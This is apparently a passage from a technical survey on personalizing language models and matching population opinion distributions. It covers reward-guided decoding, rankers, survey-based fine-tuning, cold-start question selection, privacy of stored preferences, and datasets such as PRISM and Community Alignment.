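A service can also leave the policy as it is and use reward functions to influence what it writes. In reward-guided decoding, each candidate for the next token gets a combined score:

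$$\log \pi(s\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_{\mathbf{w}}(x, y_{<t}, s)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. Ordinary reward models learn from finished responses and may score partial ones badly. *DeAL* (2024) therefore uses reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to score possible continuations of a partial response. The operator can change the balance between the two at any time. The method requires many reward calculations per response, and even a reward model that predicts a user's choices well may fail to make the text reflect those preferences.

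Best-of-$N$ waits until the responses are finished. The policy writes $N$ of them and the service keeps

$$y^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r_u(x,y)$$

where $r_u$ can be a weighted reward or any other reward model for user $u$. If 30% of a model's answers are short enough for Ben, a set of eight has a 94% chance of containing at least one. He benefits only if the reward model picks it.

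### A small ranker for large sets of candidates

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, argue that picking the right response is now the harder part of personalization. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a user's profile and had it write 64 candidates for each request. Their nine datasets cover headlines, paper titles, tweets, long answers and explanations of recommendations, with a reference text for each user. They scored candidates against these references by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

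Choosing the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L gave the largest possible gain over a single response, and this gain was still growing at 64 candidates. Four general reward models of about 8 billion parameters also read the user's profile, but the best of them achieved at most 23% of this gain on any dataset and did worse than a single unselected response on two.

The researchers' alternative is a small network that reuses what the language model has already computed. It takes the final activations for the request, the profile and the candidate, and outputs one score:

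$$\hat r_u(x,y) = f_\phi(\mathbf{h}_x, \mathbf{h}_u, \mathbf{h}_y)$$

They trained this ranker to predict the ROUGE-L scores of candidates from other requests. With 2.8 million parameters, it outperformed all four general reward models on all nine datasets. A 30-million-parameter version achieved 12% to 66% of the possible gain. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned for each dataset did better, achieving 22% to 70%.

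The small ranker scores 64 candidates in 0.1 milliseconds if the activations are available, compared with an average of 2.4 seconds for the general reward models. The current implementation has to recompute the activations, which adds 0.13 seconds. Generating the candidates still takes about 11 seconds for 64 long answers.

To avoid generating several candidates, Ma and colleagues also used the ranker to guide a single response, adjusting the next-token scores only when the language model was uncertain. On most datasets this did about as well as choosing among one to four candidates. Some of the benefit may come from always taking the highest-scoring token in the guided response, since the candidates were sampled at random. Making the ranker intervene much less often changed ROUGE-L by at most about 0.005.

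The study's main weakness is its reliance on word overlap. It used ROUGE-L for the ranker's training targets, the main test scores and the estimate of the possible gain. The best of 64 candidates by ROUGE-L will share more words with a reference than a random one, even if the user would like them all equally. The ranker's picks also scored better on BLEU, which it hadn't trained on, but BLEU counts shared words too, and no users judged the responses.

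The ranker may also have learned little about individual taste. On the recommendation datasets, swapping one user's information for another's changed the ROUGE-L of the selected responses by at most 0.0008, for both the ranker and the trained personalized reward models it was compared with. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the language model had already used the profile when writing the candidates, leaving the ranker to judge which was closest to what the user would have written.

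## Matching the spread of opinion in a population

A brevity setting or a written profile helps a model give Ben an answer that suits Ben. Distributional alignment, the aim of distributional pluralism, concerns a whole population instead: if 60% of a group would answer yes to a question, a model standing in for the group should do so 60% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani write the aim as

$$P_M(y\mid x,g) \approx P_H(y\mid x,g)$$

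where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $g$ the group. $P_M$ is the model's distribution and $P_H$ is the group's, which researchers can only estimate from a sample of respondents. The aim doesn't require variety for its own sake. If nearly everyone in the group agrees, the model should nearly always give the same answer.

### Measuring the mismatch

Total variation is half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

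$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move, so it suits options that have an order. If neighboring options are one step apart, it is

$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares choosing option $k$ or an earlier one. Suppose a survey asks residents whether they support more car-free streets:

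| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose | TV | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always the top answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

For model B, the running totals are 20%, 50% and 70%, compared with 40%, 70% and 90% for the residents. Each differs by 0.2, and the three differences add up to 0.6. Both models misplace a fifth of the answers, but model B moves them from strong support to strong opposition. The equal guess uses no information about the residents, yet it matches model A on total variation, so a score means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

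Most work in this area uses two datasets from 2023, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It had 1,498 questions on 15 topics, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Many later tests use a subset of about 500 contentious questions. GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, covers many countries and draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Its answer options often have no natural order, so researchers usually score models on it by Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

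### Why preference training narrows the answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the narrowing to the KL penalty. Say 60% of raters prefer the answer yes and 40% prefer no. Bradley–Terry fits a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, and the trained policy divides that gap by $\beta$, so

$$\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{no})}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

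If the reference model is neutral and $\beta = 1$, the policy outputs "yes" 60% of the time. But developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds of "yes" are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy outputs "yes" 98% of the time. An 80–20 split becomes odds of about a million to one. In both cases, the reward model has learned the raters' split correctly, but the policy training exaggerates it.

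The KL penalty combines two quantities. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the policy's answers are more varied, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is higher when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Ordinary training sets $\alpha = \beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ becomes 1, so a 60% preference stays at 60%, apart from the influence of the reference model, even when $\beta$ is small. In practice, an intermediate $\alpha$ worked best because text quality fell when $\alpha$ was high. Noisy labels may be part of the reason, since favoring the majority answer removes errors where raters disagree only through carelessness.

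Not every kind of training has to narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' outputs can also be more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

Researchers can measure how a model's answers to a multiple-choice question are distributed in three ways. They can read the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "A", "B" and so on, collect many answers and count them, or ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. These methods can give very different results, since a model that estimates "60% yes" may answer yes every time when asked the question itself.

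Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the three methods using GPT-4 and four other models. They used questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. To collect many answers from a model, they had it write a sequence of 30 in a single output.

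| Method | Average total variation |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.226 to 0.291 |
| Thirty answers in one output | 0.278 to 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.455 to 0.550 |
| Equal guess | 0.363 |
| Always the group's top answer | 0.712 |

Token probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, mostly because they were concentrated on one or two options. Flattening them with a temperature setting improved GPT-4's score from 0.550 to 0.273 (lower is better), but barely helped Llama 3 70B. The sequences were also at a disadvantage, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

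Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate other people's answers on two of the datasets. The workers scored 0.250 and GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204, where lower is better. The workers are a weak baseline, because people are known to be poor at guessing what the other political side thinks. Naming a group in the prompt also produced stereotyped answers. Simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Adding the group's real answers to five similar questions narrowed the gap.

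Later work has found that the best method depends on how the model was trained. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models, which have had only initial training on text, with versions trained further as assistants. When the models wrote interview answers in the role of a respondent, the base models came closer to the real spread of answers, with a total variation of 0.248 to 0.274, compared with 0.372 to 0.458 for the assistants. When the models were asked for percentages, the assistants did better than their base versions in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on percentages, had the best score, at 0.142.

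By this measure, the base models' interviews were hardly better than an equal guess, which scored 0.271. They did better on Wasserstein distance, beating the equal guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. The base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them. The test covered only 59 economics questions from a 2019 survey. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on other behavioral tasks. Most general models described a distribution better than they reproduced it, while models trained on behavioral data tended to do the opposite.

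Stated percentages can score well without matching the answers a model would give. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had three models predict national answers to the World Values Survey. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability, which is the answer the model would give. The stated percentages were also not clearly better than the token probabilities at picking a country's most common answer. They scored well because their distribution was closer in shape to that of human opinion, which is fairly flat.

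A model that guesses an even spread therefore does well wherever opinion is evenly spread. Without being told which country to imitate, OLMo 3.1 matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions. It had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers were close to evenly spread. Liu and colleagues suggest averaging a model's stated percentages with its token probabilities, weighted to keep its real top answer first. Across six models, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but total variation distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338.

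### Training on survey answers

The direct remedy is to train on surveys. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions with about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered a particular question. The model reads a description of the group and the question, and training adjusts its token probabilities $p_\theta$ to minimize

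$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_H(\cdot\mid q,g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,g)\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the question, $g$ the group and $p_H$ the group's recorded answers. If 60% of the group said yes, this loss is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of exactly 60%. Training on the group's top answer alone would push it toward 100%.

Four base models tuned on Pew surveys that don't overlap with OpinionQA had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.094–0.106 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.138–0.173 for the best prompts and 0.178 for giving every answer equal probability. Zero isn't attainable, because resampling the human respondents already produces a distance of 0.031. On questions from a different institution's survey, the distance fell from 0.160–0.206 to 0.096–0.121.

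The tuned models also worked for groups missing from the training data, such as people over 65. For Llama-2-7B, tuning closed 43% of the gap between prompting and the human floor for these groups, and 47% for the groups in the training data. More data would help, but slowly, as Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times larger would bring one of the models to 0.07.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train models on individual answers, so they don't need percentages. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including opinion surveys, poems and random draws from numerical distributions. Each training example has a description followed by several answers from the same person or process, in random order. The loss usually covers all the answers but not the description or the questions. The model has only the description when it predicts the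 first answer, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real answers. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to infer which person or process produced them. The same training therefore teaches a model both to match a population and to adapt to one member of it.

They tuned three base models and tested them on seven datasets left out of training, scoring them by Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance above). In 21 comparisons with the untuned base models, the tuned models were better in 10, no different in 10 and worse in one. The average divergence was 0.069 for the tuned models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the developers' own assistant versions. The base models put about half of their probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put more than 90% there. But the tuned models are generally worse than the assistants at ordinary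 tasks with one right answer.

Group Preference Optimization leaves the language model unchanged. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a separate small network to predict a group's answers from a few examples:

1. The language model turns each question, paired with one of its options, into a vector.
2. The network receives these vectors for some questions, along with the share of the group that chose each option.
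3. It predicts the shares for the group's remaining questions, and training corrects its errors.
4. Training repeats this with other groups and other random splits of the questions, so the network learns how to infer a group's views from examples.

For a new group, the network needs 15 or 20 examples and no further training. It beat the next-best method by 7.1% on 22 US groups in OpinionQA and by 8.4% on 14 countries in GlobalOpinionQA. That method, which fine-tuned the language model itself to learn from examples, took 4.7 times as long to train. The network only predicts scores for given answers, so a developer still has to use those scores in training or best-of-N selection to change what the language model writes.

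### Newer tests

*SimBench* (2025) combined 20 datasets and found that even the best of 45 models had limited ability to simulate groups of people. Larger models did better, but all kinds of models were worse at simulating specific demographic groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) replaces fixed-option questions with 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, for which the model must produce both the answers and their frequencies.

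*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on each stage of a survey. A model has to infer a respondent's background from an interview, continue the interview in character, predict and explain the person's attitudes, and fill in the questionnaire. The researchers also tuned three small models for these tasks. On a US survey, the tuned models correctly predicted 51% to 52% of individual answers, and the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual group answers was 0.18 to 0.21. GPT-4o, given three examples, correctly predicted 34% of individual answers, and its distance was 1.03.

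Most of that lead comes from training on other answers to the same surveys. On the researchers' own questionnaire, one model's distance was 0.054 with this training and 2.0 without it. The result shows that survey data can correct the spread of a model's answers, but it is little evidence of how the models would do on an unfamiliar survey.

### Facts and individuals

Matching opinion is the wrong aim when a question has a correct answer. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model predicting the next toss should always answer heads, since that is right most often, but a model asked for the probability of heads should answer 60%. One set of token probabilities can't serve both purposes, so Wagner and Abend argue that models should state probabilities in words.

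The same solution works for opinion. For someone who asks only once, a report that 60% of residents favor a policy is more useful than a single answer drawn from the distribution, which would hide the other views.

Limiting the method to opinion questions doesn't fully settle when to use it, because surveys also ask what people believe about the world. One SubPOP question asks how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. A pollster testing the questionnaire wants to know how the public would answer, but someone asking for herself probably wants evidence about how likely it is.

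Even within a single group, a model can match the overall spread of opinion while predicting individuals poorly. If a group splits 60–40, a model that predicts yes at random 60% of the time matches the group perfectly but is right about each member only 52% of the time. Always predicting yes would be right 60% of the time but would get the spread badly wrong. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the distributional fit. In AlignSurvey, by contrast, including three examples in the prompt brought the small untuned models about as close to the group distributions on attitudes as tuning did, but they predicted only 40% to 45% of individual attitudes, compared with 55% to 57% after tuning.

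Describing people by their demographic group may add little to predictions about them. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added components for demographic groups to a model of individual annotators, but this did not significantly improve its predictions of who would call a comment toxic. This may not matter to a pollster who needs only the totals, but for an assistant serving one person, that person's own answers are a better guide. When Zhao and colleagues gave their network 40% of a person's answers to a 30-question survey, it predicted the rest more accurately than a language model given the person's income, religion, age and other traits.

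## New users, few labels and private data

A new user hasn't given a service any answers to learn from. Recommender systems have the same difficulty, which engineers call the cold-start problem.

Some arithmetic shows how hard it is. Suppose a reward model has $K$ uncorrelated features, and two responses typically differ by 1 on each. The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so one yes-or-no answer adds at most about 1/4 to the precision of each user weight (precision is one divided by the variance). After $n$ answers, the typical error in a predicted reward gap is therefore at least about

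$$\sqrt{\frac{4K}{n}}$$

An error of 1 in the predicted log-odds turns a 50% preference into a predicted 73%. Keeping the error down to that level takes about $4K$ answers from a user, where $K$ is the number of weights fitted for that user. That is 8 answers for two weights and 128 for 32. A separate last layer for each user of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 weights, so fitting it takes about 16,400 answers per user.

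Shared structure reduces the number of answers needed from a new user in two ways. Reward factorization leaves a few weights to estimate instead of thousands, and other users' weights provide a first estimate. Starting from the average user's weights gives as much information as four answers if the standard deviation across users is 1, and as much as 16 if it is 0.5. Neither method helps a user whose taste the shared features can't express.

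### Choosing the questions

Some questions reveal more than others. Let $z$ be the user's type and $y$ the answer to a question. The expected information gain is

$$I(z;y) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(y\mid z)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, here measured in bits. Suppose a new user is equally likely to share Ana's taste or Ben's. Their choice between a long and a short answer is a coin flip, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. Once the type is known, the choice still carries 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the question gains 0.47 bits. A question on which both types choose at random also starts at 1 bit, but gains nothing.

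VPL's encoder outputs a distribution over $z$, so a developer can calculate this gain before asking a question. In VPL's simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half the queries. PReF applies a similar idea to language models, which is how about 15 questions could match the results of more than 40 random ones. It chooses the question whose difference in features $\Delta\phi$ gives the highest value of $\Delta\phi^{\top}H_t^{-1}\Delta\phi$, where the matrix $H_t$ grows with the information in the user's earlier answers.

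### Learning a starting point

The average user's weights aren't necessarily the best place to start, because some starting points adapt faster than others. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train the starting point for this purpose. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, treats each user as a small learning task and splits that user's comparisons into a support set $S_u$ and a query set $Q_u$. The inner loop starts from shared weights $\mathbf{w}_0$ and adapts them to the support set:

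$$\mathbf{w}_u = \mathbf{w}_0 - \alpha\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0; S_u)$$

The outer loop tests the adapted weights on the query set, then changes both $\mathbf{w}_0$ and the reward features to reduce

$$\sum_u c_u\,\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_u; Q_u)$$

The factor $c_u$ is larger for users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. A new user needs only the inner loop.

In the earlier example, response A beats B by 2 on detail and loses by 1 on warmth. With starting weights of (0.5, 0.5), the model gives A a 62% chance of being picked. If the user picks A, one step with $\alpha = 1$ moves the weights to (1.26, 0.12) and raises the predicted chance to 92%.

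Cai and colleagues tested the method on users who were not in the training data. Each new user supplied about three conversations on PRISM or 50 comparisons on Reddit summaries. The Reddit users in the training data each supplied 100 or 150 comparisons.

| Accuracy on unseen users | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training user | Reddit, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
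| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained reward model | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The other methods appear to use the older embeddings, so in a fair comparison the lead over the best of them is 0.4 to 0.7 points. Removing the meta-learning lowered accuracy on unseen PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%.

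Much of even this small gain could come from better shared features rather than from individual taste. The method uses two reward features, and going from one to two helped only slightly. With a single feature, a user's weight can only rescale or reverse a ranking that everyone shares. On PRISM, the inner loop also takes one step with a learning rate of 0.001, which would leave the weights in the example above almost unchanged.

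Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of unseen PRISM users was 37.9%, and 37.2% without the extra emphasis on difficult users. Both figures are below chance, but each user had only a few test conversations, so some would score that badly by luck.

### Inferring values from a short survey

Comparisons of chatbot answers mostly reflect the kind of request that produced them. A person's values change less from task to task, so *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers them from a survey and reuses the result. An encoder based on VPL turns the survey answers into a distribution over vectors of 32 numbers. A second network, a hypernetwork, turns the mean of that distribution into a steering vector, which the system adds to the activations of an otherwise unchanged Llama-3-8B. The steering vectors all have the same magnitude and differ between users only in direction.

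VISTA also chooses which questions to ask. It scores each one by how much the user's answer should reveal about their answers to the questions of interest, rather than about all 32 numbers. It stops asking when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score.

The main test used 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions, with 93.5% of the improvement that a respondent's full set of answers would give. Two questions were enough for 70%. Standard adaptive testing, which places each person on a single scale, reached at most 42% at any stopping threshold. On PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 questions with 62.5% of the improvement, no better than adaptive testing did with nearly ten.

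These percentages are shares of a small total gain. When Xu and colleagues gave the model all of a respondent's recorded answers, steering correctly predicted 64.9% of the remaining ones, compared with 63.3% for a vector based on the average respondent. Always predicting the most common answer would have been right 73% of the time. The encoder alone was 78.9% accurate, so it had learned a good deal about each person that steering did not transfer to the language model.

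On PrimeX, 18 answers raised accuracy from 60.9% to 63.3%. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points for people with minority views but fell by 3.7 points on majority views. When the model wrote opinions in free text, its agreement with the respondent's own view rose by only 1.2 points. The researchers haven't tested which questions would help most with free text.

### What stored preferences reveal

Questions that are useful for personalization also reveal a lot about the user. The main direction in VISTA's steering vectors for the World Values Survey ran from secular to religious and traditional views. It also correlated at 0.49 with respondents' scores for loyalty, respect for authority and purity on a moral questionnaire that the model had not been given. Anyone who obtains a user's vector and the model that uses it could make a fair guess at how religious that user is, even though the vector is only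 a list of numbers.

A low-rank adapter can reveal more, because it has far more parameters and can memorize phrases from its training text. Anyone with access to a written memory can read it directly.

An assistant's memory can also expose private information without a break-in. Suppose Ben once asked about a medical leave, and later asks the assistant to write to his landlord about a late rent payment. The leave explains the delay, so an assistant trying to be persuasive may mention it. Doing so would violate what privacy researchers call contextual integrity, the standard that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which the person shared it.

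Even a small chance of leaking each fact adds up over many facts and letters. If the assistant stores 50 facts that don't belong in Ben's letters, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping into any given letter, about 5% of letters will contain a leak. After 40 letters, the chance of at least one leak is 86%. Encryption doesn't prevent these leaks, because the assistant is supposed to have access to the stored facts. The service has to restrict which memories it retrieves for each task, at the risk of withholding something useful.

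### Keeping comparisons on the device

In federated learning, each user's device trains on its own data and sends the server model updates instead of the data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL to this setting. Each device has so little data that the encoder's output tends not to depend on the user, which is the posterior collapse described earlier. To prevent this, the method replaces the standard normal prior with a mixture of other users' distributions, and each device learns which of those distributions to match. The server also sorts users into groups, and an extra loss pushes the groups' vectors apart.

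They simulated devices that each held only helpfulness or only harmlessness comparisons. With ten devices and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a GPT-4o judge preferred the personalized policy to the original model 66% of the time for helpfulness and 89% for harmlessness. Federated DPO, which trains one policy for everyone, scored 48% and 77%. With 100 devices, each holding less data, the personalized policy's scores fell to 55% and 82%. In a separate test on unseen users, it scored 63% and 91%. Each evaluation covered at most 30 responses, so small differences mean little.

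The method adds modest overhead. A training round takes 18% longer than with federated DPO, and each device sends an extra 256 bytes. Koo and colleagues don't compare the method with training on pooled data, so the loss in quality from keeping data on devices remains unknown.

However, those 256 bytes are the weak point for privacy. They contain the average and spread of the user's latent vector, and the server passes them on to other users' devices. The method deliberately makes the two groups' vectors easy to tell apart, so a recipient could work out which group the user belongs to, even though the user's comparisons stay private.

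### Privacy for a whole user

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the output of training, wherever the data sits. A training procedure $T$ has it at the level of the user if

$$\Pr[T(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D')\in S] + \delta$$

for every set of outcomes $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's entire contribution. A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing Ben barely changes the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Protecting single comparisons is much weaker. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one comparison can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, but six comparisons from the same person can change it by a factor of 403.

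Developers usually achieve user-level privacy by capping how far each person can move the model in one update and adding random noise to the total. For a fixed level of privacy, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to the number of users, so it harms the model far less in a service with millions of users than in a study with 1,500. The cap also limits the influence of people with unusual tastes, whom personalization is supposed to help.

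If users don't trust the server, they can randomize their answers before sending them. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a user reports a yes-or-no answer truthfully 73% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Estimating an evenly divided opinion then takes about 4.7 times as many people as it would without randomization. If each user answers eight questions under the same total limit, each answer gets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.125, and each question needs about 257 times as many people as it would without randomization.

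None of this can hide Ben's own weights from a service that uses them. Differential privacy can protect the people whose data trained the shared features, but if it also covered the answers Ben receives, those answers would have to be almost the same whatever he preferred. His weights therefore have to stay on his device or behind ordinary access controls.

### Learning from a crowd without names

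A developer could also collect comparisons without recording who made them. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, do this for simulated robots and vehicles, with a method called P3L:

1. An encoder, trained without any preference labels, turns each recorded sequence of movements into a vector.
2. For each comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected sequence's vector from the chosen one's.
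3. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which these differences vary. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, since users may want either.
4. A new user answers a batch of comparisons, and the directions that predict these answers best get the most weight.

In the hardest task, a robot arm in a kitchen served four types of user, who each wanted a different job done. New users answered 180 comparisons in this task and 15 in an easier version with two types of user.

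| | Choices predicted, two types | Task success, two types | Choices predicted, four types | Task success, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 50.0% | 27.4% | 55.3% | 0.0% |
| VPL (uses identities) | 50.4% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 10.3% |
| P3L, anonymous | 90.4% | 33.4% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| P3L with identities | 100.0% | 83.4% | 78.4% | 66.1% |

Anonymous P3L predicted choices well, but the robot trained on its rewards rarely did the right task. When the data identified who made each choice, the encoder could learn to place sequences chosen by the same person close together, which made the robot much more successful.

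The good predictions seem to conflict with the proofs that anonymous comparisons can hide user types completely. They don't, because P3L gets almost nothing about types from the anonymous labels. Write $d_m$ for the difference vector from comparison $m$ and $\bar d$ for the average over all $M$ comparisons. Principal component analysis uses the matrix

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} d_m d_m^{\top} - \bar d\,\bar d^{\top}$$

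Reversing a label turns $d_m$ into $-d_m$, which leaves $d_m d_m^{\top}$ unchanged. The labels therefore affect the result only through the average of $d_m$, which is zero when opposing groups balance. With equal numbers of Anas and Bens, the method would find that answers differ in length, but it would find the same thing if everyone had chosen at random.

Unlike an anonymous win rate, P3L's data includes sequences that show how behaviors differ, and it links all of the new user's answers to one person. The proofs concern data without that link. The kitchen data also includes a label from every user type for each of its 2,400 pairs, which shows how the votes on each pair split but not which votes on different pairs came from the same type.

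This works when the largest differences between options are the ones people care about, such as whether a kitchen robot opens the microwave or moves the kettle. Chatbot answers also differ in ways that few users care about, such as British or American spelling, and the anonymous step does not separate these from real differences in taste. The new user is not anonymous, because the service needs to link all of that person's answers.

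## Datasets and tests of personalization

Many of these experiments use simulated users, like the four who each want a kitchen robot to do a different job. These users never change their minds and can give as many answers as the method needs. Real people give few answers and sometimes change them, so a method's results depend heavily on whose preferences the developer tested it on.

### Real people with identities

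Most of the tests with real people described above used PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey and then held about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something people around them disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate at each turn. The dataset was collected over a month at the end of 2023 and contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a participant's ID.

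Some design choices make it hard to learn individual tastes from PRISM. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same responses, and their ratings may differ only because they were asking about different subjects. After the first turn, both responses came from the same model and were more alike. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to stay within 50 words, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. This limit was sensible for comparing models, but it leaves little to learn about people like Ana and Ben.

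The participants differed over which models they liked. In the US sample, even the most popular model was people's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. But the preferences people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. A profile built from a questionnaire may therefore miss what decides their choices.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the pooled one. The correlation averaged 0.04 when models were scored with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 when they were scored with Elo. This large gap suggests that the low figure partly reflects the scoring method. A ranking based on one person's votes is also noisy, and noise alone pulls the correlation toward zero. In PRISM, even pooled rankings changed noticeably from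 one random sample of 100 people to the next.

Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has more data from each person than PRISM, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator against 19. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people compared the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

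The dataset's designers also changed how they generated the responses. They had surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, who chose answers ranging from traditional to secular and from stressing security to stressing self-expression. But the 21 models they tested almost always wrote secular, self-expressive answers in English. When they sampled four responses in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

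They then measured how much this similarity between responses matters for learning. A GPT-4o judge relabeled PRISM's opening turns as if everyone preferred, say, traditional values. Models fine-tuned on these labels beat their original versions only about half the time when the same judge compared them on that value. Models fine-tuned on responses written to differ won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Using one judge for both labeling and grading probably inflates the win rates, but this applies to both sets of responses. A personalized method may therefore do poorly on PRISM because the dataset's responses hardly differ in ways that its users care about.

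### Why simulated users flatter a method

UltraFeedback-P, the simulated data that Poddar and colleagues used to test VPL, leaves out the pairs on which all users agreed. Such filtering can widen VPL's lead over a pooled reward even when users' tastes stay the same. In another of their datasets, two users rank four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and the worst but not on the order of the middle two. The pooled reward was 95% accurate over all pairs, but only 63% accurate on a version with only the pairs that divided the users. VPL was 100% accurate on both.

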